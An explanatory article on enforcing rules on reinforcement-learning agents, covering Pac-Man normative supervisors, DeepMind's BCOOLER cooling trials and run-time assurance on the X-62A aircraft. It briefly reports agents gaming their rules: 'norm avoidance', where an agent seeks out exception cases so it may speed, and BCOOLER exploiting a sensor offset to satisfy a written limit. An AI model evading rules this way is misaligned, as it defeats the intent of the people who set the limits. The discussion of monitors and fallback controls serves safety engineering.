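The idea of breaking as few rules as possible comes from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who wrote about conflicting commands in the Vedas. It makes the supervisor's choice easy to explain but has weaknesses. In the first example, moving east takes Pac-Man onto a ghost's cell, while stopping breaks the rule only if a ghost comes closer, yet the two actions score the same. Every rule also counts equally, so the supervisor prefers breaking one vital rule to breaking two trivial ones. A designer who splits a prohibition into two rules doubles its influence, perhaps without meaning to.

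Neufeld and colleagues break the tie by adding a rule that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. This is a *contrary-to-duty* obligation, which takes effect when the agent violates another obligation. The standard example in philosophy is that Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must do it gently. With the new rule, moving east or west breaks two rules and stopping breaks one, so the supervisor allows only stopping. It still reports eating the ghost as a violation.

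Temporal logic, which the water tank's shield uses, does not handle such rules well. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni prove in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* that no formula in linear temporal logic can behave exactly like an obligation. A formula can still describe the sequences of states that violate no rule, and a designer can write exceptions into a rule's conditions, so that "do $p$, except that you may refrain when $q$" becomes "do $p$ when $q$ is false". Their algorithm does this translation automatically but has trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply only after a violation.

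### Results with and without the supervisor

In the 2022 tests, the agent trained on 250 games and then played 1,000. Hatschka and colleagues later ran the same kind of test with a different supervisor, based on *answer set programming*, in which a designer describes the acceptable solutions and a solver searches for the best one. Each obligation is a "weak constraint" with a weight and a level. The solver first minimises the total weight of broken constraints at the highest level, then at each lower level in turn.

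"Vegetarian" Pac-Man may eat orange ghosts but not blue ones. "Weak vegan" Pac-Man has three rules. It must never eat the blue ghost (level 3), must not eat the orange ghost unless it has already eaten a ghost (level 2), and must stop for one move after eating any ghost (level 2).

| Rules | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game (blue / orange) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
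| Vegan | Original | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 / 0.020 |
| Vegan | Answer-set | 91.2% | 1,217 | 0.013 / 0.018 |
| Vegetarian | Original | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.00 / 0.79 |
| Vegetarian | Answer-set | 90.6% | 1,366 | 0.001 / 0.788 |
| Weak vegan | Answer-set | 89.9% | 1,204 | 0.002 / 0.043 |
| Vegan, power pellets off limits | Original | 13.9% | 28 | 0 / 0 |
| Vegan, areas around them off limits | Original | 0% | −175 | 0 / 0 |

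The original supervisor cut ghosts eaten per game from 1.74 to 0.043, and the agent won about as often as before. Most of the remaining violations happened when Pac-Man was trapped between two scared ghosts. The prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average to find the compliant actions. The search for a lesser evil, which was rarely needed, took about 46 milliseconds.

Hatschka and colleagues report that their supervisor was faster than the original, with an average running time of under 7 seconds compared with about 10, and that Pac-Man ate fewer ghosts under both sets of rules. The finding about ghosts is doubtful. In the vegan games, Pac-Man ate 31 ghosts with their supervisor and 43 with the original over 1,000 games, a difference that could be chance. For the vegetarian games, they compare their results with the original supervisor's figures from a pilot of 100 games. In the full run of 1,000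 games, shown in the table, the original supervisor did just as well as theirs.

The weak vegan test is the best evidence that priorities work. Pac-Man ate 2 blue ghosts per 1,000 games, down from 13 in the vegan games, and 43 orange ghosts, up from 18. The ranking should produce this shift when Pac-Man has to eat one or the other, although the permission to eat orange ghosts after the first one probably accounts for part of the increase in orange ghosts eaten.

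The last two rows show how a supervisor that does not plan ahead can hurt performance. To prevent traps, Neufeld and colleagues banned Pac-Man from eating power pellets, so that the ghosts would never become scared. Pac-Man can clear the maze without them but won only 13.9 percent of games. The agent had learned without this rule, so it kept trying to move onto a power pellet. When the supervisor removed that move, the second-best action was sometimes to stop, and Pac-Man could stand still until a ghost caught it. The wider ban also covered food pellets that Pac-Man needed to win.

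### Training on compliance

Neufeld's 2022 paper on benevolent Pac-Man addresses this by using the prover during training. The agent receives a second reward, which is −1 whenever the prover finds its action forbidden and 0 otherwise. It learns two estimates for every action, the expected game score $Q_x$ and the expected penalty $Q_N$. It can then choose the action with the highest weighted sum $Q_x + w\,Q_N$, or it can give $Q_N$ strict priority by keeping only the actions with the highest $Q_N$ and choosing the one with the highest $Q_x$ among them. Under strict priority, the size of the penalty doesn't matter, because doubling it doubles every $Q_N$ and leaves their order unchanged.

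Neufeld tested both versions on a 5 × 3 grid with one ghost, using 9,000 training games and 1,000 test games. The two versions learned the same behaviour.

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Ordinary training, supervisor | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Trained on compliance | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Trained on compliance, supervisor | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

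Training the agent to comply, without the supervisor, left about one violation in every seven games. The supervisor alone prevented all violations but made the agent much worse at the game. Combining the two worked best because the agent had learned a strategy that needed few corrections. Neufeld illustrates the difference with a car whose route crosses a private road. A supervisor can stop the car at the entrance, but a car trained to follow the rule would have chosen another route.

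A test in the large maze showed that the supervisor makes it easier to change the rules. Neufeld added a permission to eat blue ghosts. With a supervisor, the ordinarily trained agent ate 0.83 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones. The agent trained on compliance ignored the permission even after learning under the new rules, because its inputs counted nearby ghosts without recording their colour. After Neufeld added the colours to its inputs, it ate blue ghosts but still ate 20 orange ones in 1,000 games.

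If an agent cannot avoid a violation, a flat penalty also gives it no reason to choose a milder one. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, therefore counts how many obligations each action violates. The test case is a merchant who must avoid dangerous areas but, if bandits attack there, must hand over the goods instead of fighting. Neufeld also computes the theorem prover's answers in advance, so the agent doesn't have to run the prover at every step.

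### Weights, strict orders and exceptions

Weights and strict orders can lead to different choices. Suppose the delivery drone is low on battery. It can land on a crowded square, which breaks the rule about people, or fly on through a restricted cell with its battery below 20 percent, which breaks the rules about restricted cells and battery. The designer gives the rule about people a weight of 5 and the other two a weight of 3 each. Landing then has a penalty of 5 and flying on has a penalty of 6, so the drone lands. Under the strict order in the drone's specification, the rule about people ranks above the other two, so the drone flies on.

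Raising the weight for people to 7 would fix this case, but on a route that crosses two restricted cells on a low battery, the weights would add up to 9. Weights reproduce a strict order only if each one exceeds the largest possible total from the lower-ranked rules, which is hard to guarantee when violations can repeat.

A strict order has the opposite problem, because it never allows a small risk of breaking an important rule in return for a large benefit elsewhere. In the large maze, Neufeld's strictly ranked agent stayed at its starting position for the whole game, since it could not break a rule there. The weighted agent won 91.9 percent of its 1,000 games and ate 34 ghosts in total. One remedy is to have the agent treat all actions with an expected penalty below a threshold, say 0.1, as equally good and choose among them by game score. The designer then has to justify the threshold,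 much like a cost limit.

In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed *rulebooks*, which are ranked sets of rules for self-driving cars. A rulebook can leave two rules unranked relative to each other, whereas the answer-set encoding makes every pair of obligations comparable. The encoding can use levels and weights together, with levels setting a strict order and weights handling trade-offs within a level.

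Exceptions do not require a ranking of the whole rule set, since each one concerns a particular conflict. They also change what counts as a violation. Neufeld gives the example of a parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital. If the emergency is an exception to the speed limit, the parent has broken no rule. If the duty to save the child only outranks the speed limit, the parent has still broken the limit, and a designer could record this or attach a small penalty. The penalty makes sense if the agent caused the conflict, because it encourages the agent to avoid such situations.

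Neufeld and colleagues also tested an exception that takes effect after a violation. Once Pac-Man had been forced to eat one ghost, it could eat any others. It broke the vegan rule 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. They suggest that the extra rewards led the agent into more traps. However, Pac-Man ate 43 ghosts under the plain vegan rule, and the difference between 43 and 55 could be due to chance.

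### Restraining bolts

The restraining bolt of De Giacomo and colleagues influences the agent only through rewards and extra information. Each rule is a temporal-logic formula with a reward for satisfying it. An automaton tracks the agent's progress toward satisfying the formula, and the agent observes the automaton's state.

This lets the agent follow rules about facts it cannot observe. For example, the drinks-serving robot from the action-masking tests doesn't need access to a guest's age, because the bolt has it, and the robot learns which behaviour earns the extra reward at each stage. Nobody has to specify how the bolt's facts relate to the robot's observations.

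Because each formula has its own reward, priorities between rules are numerical weights, with the same drawbacks as in the drone example. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) changed the method to penalise violations instead of rewarding compliance. Its case studies include exceptions and contrary-to-duty obligations.

### Where the rules come from

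In the Pac-Man experiments, the researchers wrote the rules and used the supervisor's violation reports to improve them. In the vegetarian pilot, Pac-Man ate one blue ghost in 100 games. The reports showed that a seemingly harmless move could cause this. If Pac-Man and a ghost reach a power pellet together, the ghost becomes scared just in time for Pac-Man to eat it. The researchers added a rule to avoid power pellet locations when a ghost was near, and Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts in the next 100 games. With more training, it ate none in 1,000 games even without the new rule, so the tests provide little evidence that the rule was necessary.

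Alcaraz's (2026) thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, automates part of this work. Its pipeline casts the learning agent as Pinocchio and a group of advisers as Jiminy Cricket. The advisers represent stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer and the police, and they argue about whether a rule applies in the current situation. One argument may defeat the rule, and another may defeat that argument and so restore the rule. The outcome determines the compliance signal from which the agent learns.

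The designer still has to supply the rule, either directly or with an existing method for extracting rules from data. An algorithm called ARIA then learns the rule's exceptions from records of behaviour and presents them as a graph of arguments that people can read. Because the records may include violations of the rule, ARIA could mistake a common violation, such as speeding on an empty road, for an exception. Someone should therefore check the graph before an agent uses it.

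Exceptions also allow what Alcaraz calls *norm avoidance*, in which an agent evades rules by making them inapplicable. If a taxi may speed when it carries a sick passenger, for example, an agent might learn to seek out sick passengers so that it can drive faster. A supervisor that checks only whether each action is allowed would not stop it, because the agent would never break the speed rule. Alcaraz proposes ways to discourage this during training and tests them in small environments, some of which also offer the agent a fully compliant route to its goal.

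## Cooling two commercial buildings within the limits set by facility managers

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials in which DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane let a learning agent run the cooling plants at two real sites. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The teams had to get the rules from the people who managed the buildings, unlike the rules for Pac-Man, which researchers wrote themselves.

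In such a plant, chillers cool water, and pumps send it around the building to absorb heat. A second water loop carries the heat from the chillers to cooling towers outside. In cold weather, some plants can cool the water without running the chillers' compressors, which engineers call free cooling. A rule-based program, the Sequence of Operations, normally decides which machines run and gives them setpoints (targets such as a water temperature). The agent, BCOOLER, took over these decisions every five minutes, and its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use. The controllers that keep each machine at its setpoint stayed in place. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, call this arrangement supervisory and distinguish it from designs in which the agent replaces those controllers.

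### The facility configuration

A *facility configuration* lists the sensors BCOOLER can read at a site, the actions it can take, its objective and its constraints. These were the actions at one of the sites:

| Action | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| Water temperature of chillers 1, 2 and 3 (one setpoint each) | 40 to 52 °F |
| Chillers running in normal mode | 0, 1, 2 or 3 |
| Cooling towers running | 1, 2 or 3 |
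| Cooling tower water temperature | 40 to 100 °F |
| Flow through the condenser pumps (outdoor loop) | 700 to 5,400 gallons per minute |
| Condenser pumps running | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Pressure difference in the chilled-water loop | 12.5 to 20 psi |
| Chilled-water pumps running | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Chillers in free cooling | 0, 1, 2 or 3 |
| Water temperature in free cooling | 42 to 52 °F |

As with the drone's permit line, the agent cannot request anything outside the table.

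The constraints are inequalities of two kinds. An *action constraint* limits what the agent may request, for example $a_1 \le 42$, where $a_1$ is the temperature setpoint of a chiller. An *observation constraint* limits what a sensor will read afterwards, for example

$$\max(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_T) \le 45,$$

where $\theta_t$ is a temperature reading $t$ steps from now. BCOOLER had 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints.

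Some of the limits moved with conditions. The most complicated one that Luo and colleagues print is

$$t_1 \le \min\Bigl(h_3,\; 3 + \max\bigl(h_1, \min\bigl(l_1,\; l_1 + \tfrac{h_1 - l_1}{h_2 - l_2}(o_1 - l_2)\bigr)\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $t_1$ is a measured temperature and the other symbols are a mixture of measurements and values chosen by the facility manager. If $h_1$ is below $l_1$ and $l_2$ is below $h_2$, the formula describes a sliding limit. As $o_1$ rises from $l_2$ to $h_2$, the highest permitted temperature falls from $l_1 + 3$ to $h_1 + 3$, and it never exceeds $h_3$. A facility manager could probably say this in a sentence, but few could check the formula.

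Luo and colleagues considered putting the observation constraints in the reward as penalties, since the buildings could tolerate small violations. They found it very hard to get specific penalty values from people, the difficulty Ramirez and colleagues describe. Managers could more easily give a maximum water temperature.

### One decision

Every five minutes, the program goes through these steps, and it has about a minute to finish:

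1. It considers combinations of the actions in the table. The five counts of machines can be combined in $4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 4 = 432$ ways. With only four values for each of the seven continuous setpoints, there are $4^7 = 16{,}384$ ways to combine those, so the total is about 7 million. Luo and colleagues put it on the order of 10 million.
2. It applies the action constraints. To avoid listing millions of combinations, the program builds candidates one setpoint at a time and drops the values that break a constraint before it adds the next setpoint. About 100,000 candidates remain, and if there are more, it keeps a random sample of about that size. Most candidates are close to the current settings, so the agent can make fine adjustments, but a few are further away.
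3. It predicts what each candidate would do. Ten neural networks with the same design but different starting weights estimate the energy use and the 24 constrained readings over the next 15 minutes. For each reading, the program computes the mean $\mu$ of the ten predictions and their standard deviation $\sigma$. If the upper limit is $u$, the candidate passes only if $\mu + \sigma \le u$.
4. It chooses among the candidates that pass. In 95 percent of decisions, it takes the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a standard deviation to discourage choices on which the networks disagree. In the other 5 percent, it explores by picking at random, favouring candidates with low predicted energy use and a lot of disagreement.
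5. It sends the choice to the building management system, which runs its own safety checks and can change the action before the equipment receives it.

Suppose the limit is 45 °F and the networks predict a maximum of 44.6 °F for two candidate actions, with a standard deviation of 0.3 °F for one and 0.6 °F for the other. Adding the standard deviation to the prediction gives 44.9 °F for the first, which passes, and 45.2 °F for the second, which fails. The agent never bypasses this filter to explore, whereas Brorholt and colleagues let their agent try blocked actions when it explored.

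The networks predict the temperature, not whether it breaks a limit. If a manager lowers the limit from 45 to 44 °F, the new limit applies from the next decision without retraining. A limit on a sensor whose readings the networks don't yet predict would require a new output and more training.

### What the two kinds of constraint guarantee

The action constraints are certain to hold because the program can check each requested setpoint against a limit before sending it. But they apply only to the request, so a chiller set to 42 °F may still deliver warmer water if it is overloaded or its sensor is wrong.

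Luo and colleagues designed BCOOLER to satisfy the observation constraints if the prediction model is correct, which is weaker than an unconditional guarantee. The safety margin $\sigma$ measures how much the predictions of ten networks differ, but networks trained on the same data can all make the same wrong prediction. It also doesn't measure how much the weather or the number of people in the building might change in the next 15 minutes.

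A more basic fault in early versions of the model was that the networks could predict well from the state of the plant while ignoring the actions, because the Sequence of Operations had used many of the same settings throughout the historical data. Such a model predicts nearly the same temperature for every candidate, so the filter passes or rejects almost all of them together. The low prediction error did not reveal this. The team found the fault by changing one action at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected, for example that running two chillers uses more energy than running one when the building needs little cooling. They turned a few dozen such relationships into tests for new models. They also chose the networks' inputs by hand and trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although there was about ten times as much from the old controller.

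The 15-minute horizon is another weakness. Chillers were not allowed to switch on and off more than once every two hours, so turning one off may be harmless for 15 minutes but leave the building short of cooling an hour later. Unlike the water tank's shield, BCOOLER had no formal model for working out such delayed effects. The team therefore wrote rules to set the number of chillers, based on engineers' knowledge and past data, instead of leaving that choice to the learned part. They also left the order in which chillers start to the existing system, because the order has effects that last for weeks.

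### Handing control back

When no candidate action satisfies BCOOLER's constraints, the agent hands control to the Sequence of Operations. It cannot look for the lesser evil, as Neufeld and colleagues' supervisor would, because its constraints have no priorities. The Sequence of Operations also takes over automatically if BCOOLER violates a constraint by more than a tolerated amount. Either the development team or Trane could switch the agent off at any time if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations.

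The old controller is the default. BCOOLER's recommendations take effect only after an operator flips a switch, and if control returns to the old controller, someone at Trane has to flip the switch again. A fault therefore cannot put the agent in control or let it keep regaining control after each failure.

Nobody proved that the old controller keeps every reading within its limits from the state in which it takes over. But it had run the building before, and because a building warms up slowly, it has much more time to work than a back-up controller in an aircraft.

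### Three months at each site

The agent and the Sequence of Operations ran each plant on alternate days for three months, so both faced similar weather and demand. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each change of controller. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the two controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time spent in it.

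BCOOLER used 9 percent less energy than the Sequence of Operations at one site and 13 percent less at the other. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, assigns the 9 percent to the university and the 13 percent to the mixed-use building, following the order in which the BCOOLER paper introduces them. Engineers had tuned the Sequence of Operations before the trials, so it was a better controller than many buildings have. BCOOLER saved more in cool weather and at low load, when the machines had spare capacity, and less on hot days. Both tests took place between the warm and cool seasons. Rawat describes the evidence as two live experiments, not a long-term deployment.

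The design of BCOOLER's trials compares well with other work. In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 104 papers on field tests of advanced building control. They judged that 71 percent used methods that may give unreliable estimates, such as comparing a real building with a simulated baseline or testing for less than a week. BCOOLER's trials avoided both of these problems. In the tests they considered reliable, commercial buildings saved an average of 15 percent of energy, so BCOOLER's savings of 9 and 13 percent are plausible.

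The evidence on safety is less precise. In one of the trials, BCOOLER satisfied the observation constraints most of the time, at a rate comparable to the old controller's, so by this measure it was about as safe as normal operation. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, so the violation rate partly reflects how well people had written the constraints.

### Limits that were hard to write down

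Facility managers could easily tell whether something was wrong in a given situation, but listing every limit in advance, as inequalities, was new to them. Some of the resulting constraints contradicted each other, and the team noticed only when the agent had no actions left. In other cases, the team compared BCOOLER's choices with those of the old controller, the Sequence of Operations, and found that the old controller was taking actions that the constraints forbade. The team then worked with Trane to relax the limits.

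These corrections were reasonable because the written list was stricter than the managers' own practice. They also gave the agent more freedom to save energy, so some of the savings are due to the specification.

The limits also depended on the sensors. Some sensors got stuck, jumped or drifted, and some reported in different units from those used in the constraints. For example, if an upper limit of 45 °F were applied to a sensor that reports in Celsius, water at 44 °C (111 °F) would pass.

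BCOOLER learned to work around a sensor error. The limit of 45 °F applied to a sensor on the main supply pipe, but a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the main sensor to exactly 45 °F. This was a legitimate saving if the main sensor was right, but if that sensor had been reading 2 °F too low, the water would have been too warm without breaking any written limit.

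### How later systems state their limits

Experimenting on a live plant remains difficult. In *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, some of whom also worked on BCOOLER, write that researchers have to negotiate the amount of exploration with the facility, which usually wants the agent to start saving energy soon. They built a simulator with a set of tasks, for which researchers define the constraints separately. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) also describes training in a simulator, because learning online could overheat a data centre or breach its service requirements.

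Later systems often treat limits on commands much as BCOOLER does. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Co-Design and Operation of Chiller and Thermal Energy Storage* (2026) masks infeasible actions both when the agent chooses one and when it updates its value estimates. A baseline agent in *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026) outputs numbers between −1 and 1, and a fixed formula converts them to the equipment's physical range, so its commands always stay within that range. The reward penalizes violations of its other limits.

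Penalties are also the usual way to handle predicted quantities such as temperature. Khabbazi and colleagues found that field studies of reinforcement learning typically used penalties in the reward to discourage discomfort and exceeding equipment limits, because most of the algorithms do not readily accept constraints. In *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management*, Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha (2025) rank the hard constraints by importance. At each step, their agent is penalized only for the most important one it has broken, and energy use counts only once it has met them all. They report 28 percent less electricity use over two months than with the existing rules. However, the agent broke the limit on a chiller's minimum load, one of the limits they treated as soft, more often than those rules did.

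A penalty can also work well in practice. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran a learned controller in a commercial data centre for 2,000 hours. It saved 14 to 21 percent of the cooling energy, with no violations of the temperature limits. For each sensor in the aisles that supply cold air to the servers, the reward subtracts

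$$\beta \ln\bigl(1 + e^{T - \rho}\bigr),$$

where $T$ is the temperature, $\rho$ the limit and $\beta$ a weight. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty is 0.05 at three degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 3.05 at three degrees above it, so the agent has a reason to stay well clear. The limit is readable in the formula, but a change to it requires retraining, unlike in BCOOLER.

*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a system that corrects the agent's actions after it has chosen them. Combined with initial training on examples of existing control, this led to far fewer temperature violations than penalties alone. In Zhan and colleagues' trial, the data centre's operator at first let the agent control only 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room. The operator raised this to 6 and then to all 11 only after the agent had proved effective.

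## An AI-flown fighter aircraft with flight limits enforced outside the agent

A back-up controller in a fighter aircraft may have only seconds to correct an agent's mistakes, far less time than one in a building. The US Air Force has still let learning agents fly the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 whose flight computers can imitate other aircraft. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the best-known tests under its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which uses dogfighting (close-range air combat) as its test problem.

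### From simulation to a dogfight

The agents learned by flying billions of simulated engagements, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE at DARPA, said the agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation. But the simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so an agent could win with manoeuvres that would have broken a real aircraft. The developers added structural limits before the live flights.

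Agents from four developers first flew the aircraft in December 2022, against simulated opponents. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulated results. By September 2023, the team had made 21 test flights and changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to the Air Force statement *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024).

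In September 2023, an agent flew dogfights against a crewed F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered that distance in just over a second.

### Safety trips and safety pilots

A system of "safety trips", much older than the agents, protected the aircraft. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that the system dates from the late 1990s and monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Engineers upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022 to run machine-learning models but did not change the trips.

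Bill Gray, the chief test pilot of the Air Force Test Pilot School, told The Air Current that after a trip, things seem to get worse before they slowly improve. The trips therefore have to act early enough to leave room for the recovery. The safety pilots can also disengage the agent themselves.

The team also judged the agents by the training rules that human pilots follow in practice combat. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that James Valpiani, then commandant of the school, defined trust as achieving the aims of a dogfight while complying with such norms. A speaker in a DARPA video, quoted in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, says the agents never violated the training rules during the campaign.

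Only official statements support this claim and Kohler's report that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. Officials withheld the win/loss ratio for "national security" reasons, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). Their statements also give no count of automatic safety trips. That count would be better evidence of the agent's behavior than the unused switch, because the agent could have run into the limits repeatedly without any pilot intervening.

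### Flights since 2023

In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in an AI-controlled F-16 as it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp, 2024). The Aviationist (2026) describes a later campaign in which a Lockheed Martin agent practised evading missiles. The company says the campaign included over 100 test points (planned test conditions) and that its engineers tested software updates within hours.

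*X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026, agents used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times over eight flights. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) describes a parallel programme that tested "enhanced safety rules", which stop an autonomous aircraft from violating limits set by its user. These rules seem closer to an editable specification than the fixed safety trips do, but the Air Force has given little detail about them.

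Agents have also moved beyond the X-62A. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was flying a standard F-16 with an added autonomy kit. The kit lets the pilot change between human and AI control with a switch.

### Run-time assurance

The safety trips are an example of *run-time assurance*, which descends from the Simplex architecture. It has an untrusted controller (here the agent), a monitor, a trusted back-up controller and a rule for switching between the two controllers. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, give the rule as

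$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{agent}} & \text{if the predicted next state is in } S_h \\ u_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $S_h$ is a set of states from which the system can stay within its limits. A designer can define this set in advance, or the monitor can work it out during operation. In the second case, the monitor simulates the agent's command for one step and then the back-up for many more. If the simulated path stays within every limit, the agent's command goes through.

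Suppose an aircraft is descending at 50 m/s towards an altitude floor. The back-up takes one second to react and then reduces the descent rate by 20 m/s every second. The aircraft loses 50 metres during the delay and another $50^2 / (2 \cdot 20) = 62.5$ metres during the pull-up, so the back-up must take over at least 112.5 metres above the floor.

The water tank's shield allows every action after which *some* sequence of valve settings is safe. This monitor checks only one back-up maneuver, so it may refuse a command that a better maneuver could have recovered from. A stronger pull-up would let the agent fly lower without any change to the floor.

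### Replacing an agent within hours

If the monitor and the back-up keep the aircraft safe whatever command arrives, the safety argument doesn't depend on how the agent works. Engineers can qualify the monitor and back-up once and replace the agent without qualifying the aircraft again. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credits the safety trips for the fast pace of the tests. AFRL's team could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours, without airworthiness problems. Gray told The Air Current that every test flight counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16.

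As Valpiani said in 2024, there was no civil or military way to certify a machine-learning agent for flight-critical systems. The trips let the Air Force test agents without solving that problem. However, they protect only against the dangers that their limits cover. A trip also gives control to a person, so a drone with nobody on board would need a back-up that can finish the flight.

Test teams also control the conditions of a flight. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a planned formation flight with a neural-network controller. Under the plan, a human flies the aircraft into and out of the test range, the team tries every scenario in simulation first, and extra space between the aircraft gives a safety pilot time to recover. An operational aircraft could not rely on having all of these safeguards.

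### A floor at 1,000 metres

Switching to a back-up interrupts what the agent was doing. A *control barrier function* allows smaller corrections by limiting how fast the aircraft may approach a boundary. It is the usual way to state limits on continuous motion, because a discrete shield would have to divide every height, speed and angle into ranges.

The designer chooses a function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive whenever the limit holds. For a floor of 1,000 metres, $h = H - 1000$, where $H$ is the altitude. The aircraft must then satisfy

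$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, here the vertical speed, and $\alpha$ is a rate constant. With $\alpha = 0.1$ per second, the limits are:

| Altitude | $h$ | Permitted vertical speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 m | 500 m | Descent of at most 50 m/s |
| 1,100 m | 100 m | Descent of at most 10 m/s |
| 1,000 m | 0 m | No descent |
| 950 m | −50 m | Climb of at least 5 m/s |

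If the aircraft always descends as fast as the condition allows, its height above the floor is $h(t) = h(0)\,e^{-0.1t}$. From an altitude of 1,500 metres, it reaches 1,100 metres after 16 seconds and then keeps approaching the floor without crossing it.

To interfere as little as possible, the filter looks for the permitted action nearest to the agent's choice. If the agent requests a vertical speed $v_{\text{agent}}$, the filter solves

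$$\min_v\,(v - v_{\text{agent}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \ge -\alpha h,$$

and the answer is $v = \max(v_{\text{agent}}, -\alpha h)$. A request to descend at 30 m/s goes through unchanged at 1,500 metres but becomes a descent of 10 m/s at 1,100 metres.

With several commands, the filter can divide the correction between them. Suppose the floor follows a mountainside that rises one metre for every two metres of forward flight. The aircraft is 100 metres above it, and the agent requests level flight at 200 m/s. If $v_x$ is the forward speed and $v_z$ the vertical speed, the condition is

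$$v_z - 0.5\,v_x \ge -10.$$

For the agent's request, the left side is −100, which is 90 too low. The shortest correction is the vector $(-0.5, 1)$ multiplied by $90 / (0.5^2 + 1^2) = 72$. The filter therefore reduces the forward speed by 36 m/s to 164 m/s and adds a climb of 72 m/s, which meets the condition exactly. With more limits or commands, the same calculation becomes a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly.

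The answer is useful only if the aircraft can carry it out. In the first example, following the limit at 1,500 metres requires an upward acceleration of $\alpha^2 h = 5$ m/s², about half a g (the acceleration due to gravity). If the designer raised $\alpha$ to 0.5, the limit would let the aircraft descend at 250 m/s at that height, but staying within it would then require 125 m/s², almost 13 g, which no fighter could achieve. Much of the difficulty is therefore finding a function whose condition the aircraft can always meet.

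### Barrier functions on the X-62A

*Guardrails*, a filter based on barrier functions, flew on the X-62A in September 2024. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) believe this was the first such flight on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. A human pilot took the agent's place and tried to break the limits.

Guardrails simulates a back-up manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the current state. It then computes a margin $h_I$, which is positive if the aircraft would stay within its limits throughout the turn and complete it. Instead of solving for the nearest permitted action, it blends the pilot's command with the back-up's:

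$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h_I)}.$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how early the back-up's share of the command grows. If $h_I$ were a distance and $\beta$ were 0.01 per metre, the back-up would supply under 1 percent of the command at a margin of 500 metres, 37 percent at 100 metres and all of it at zero. Blending needs less computation than optimising because the program doesn't have to calculate how the whole simulated turn would change with each part of the current state.

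Over five flights and 14 test points, Guardrails kept the aircraft within its altitude limits and out of restricted airspace, even when the pilot tried to break several limits at once. With a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, the pilot always kept partial control. But the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a limit, and the filter intervened earlier than necessary near the floor.

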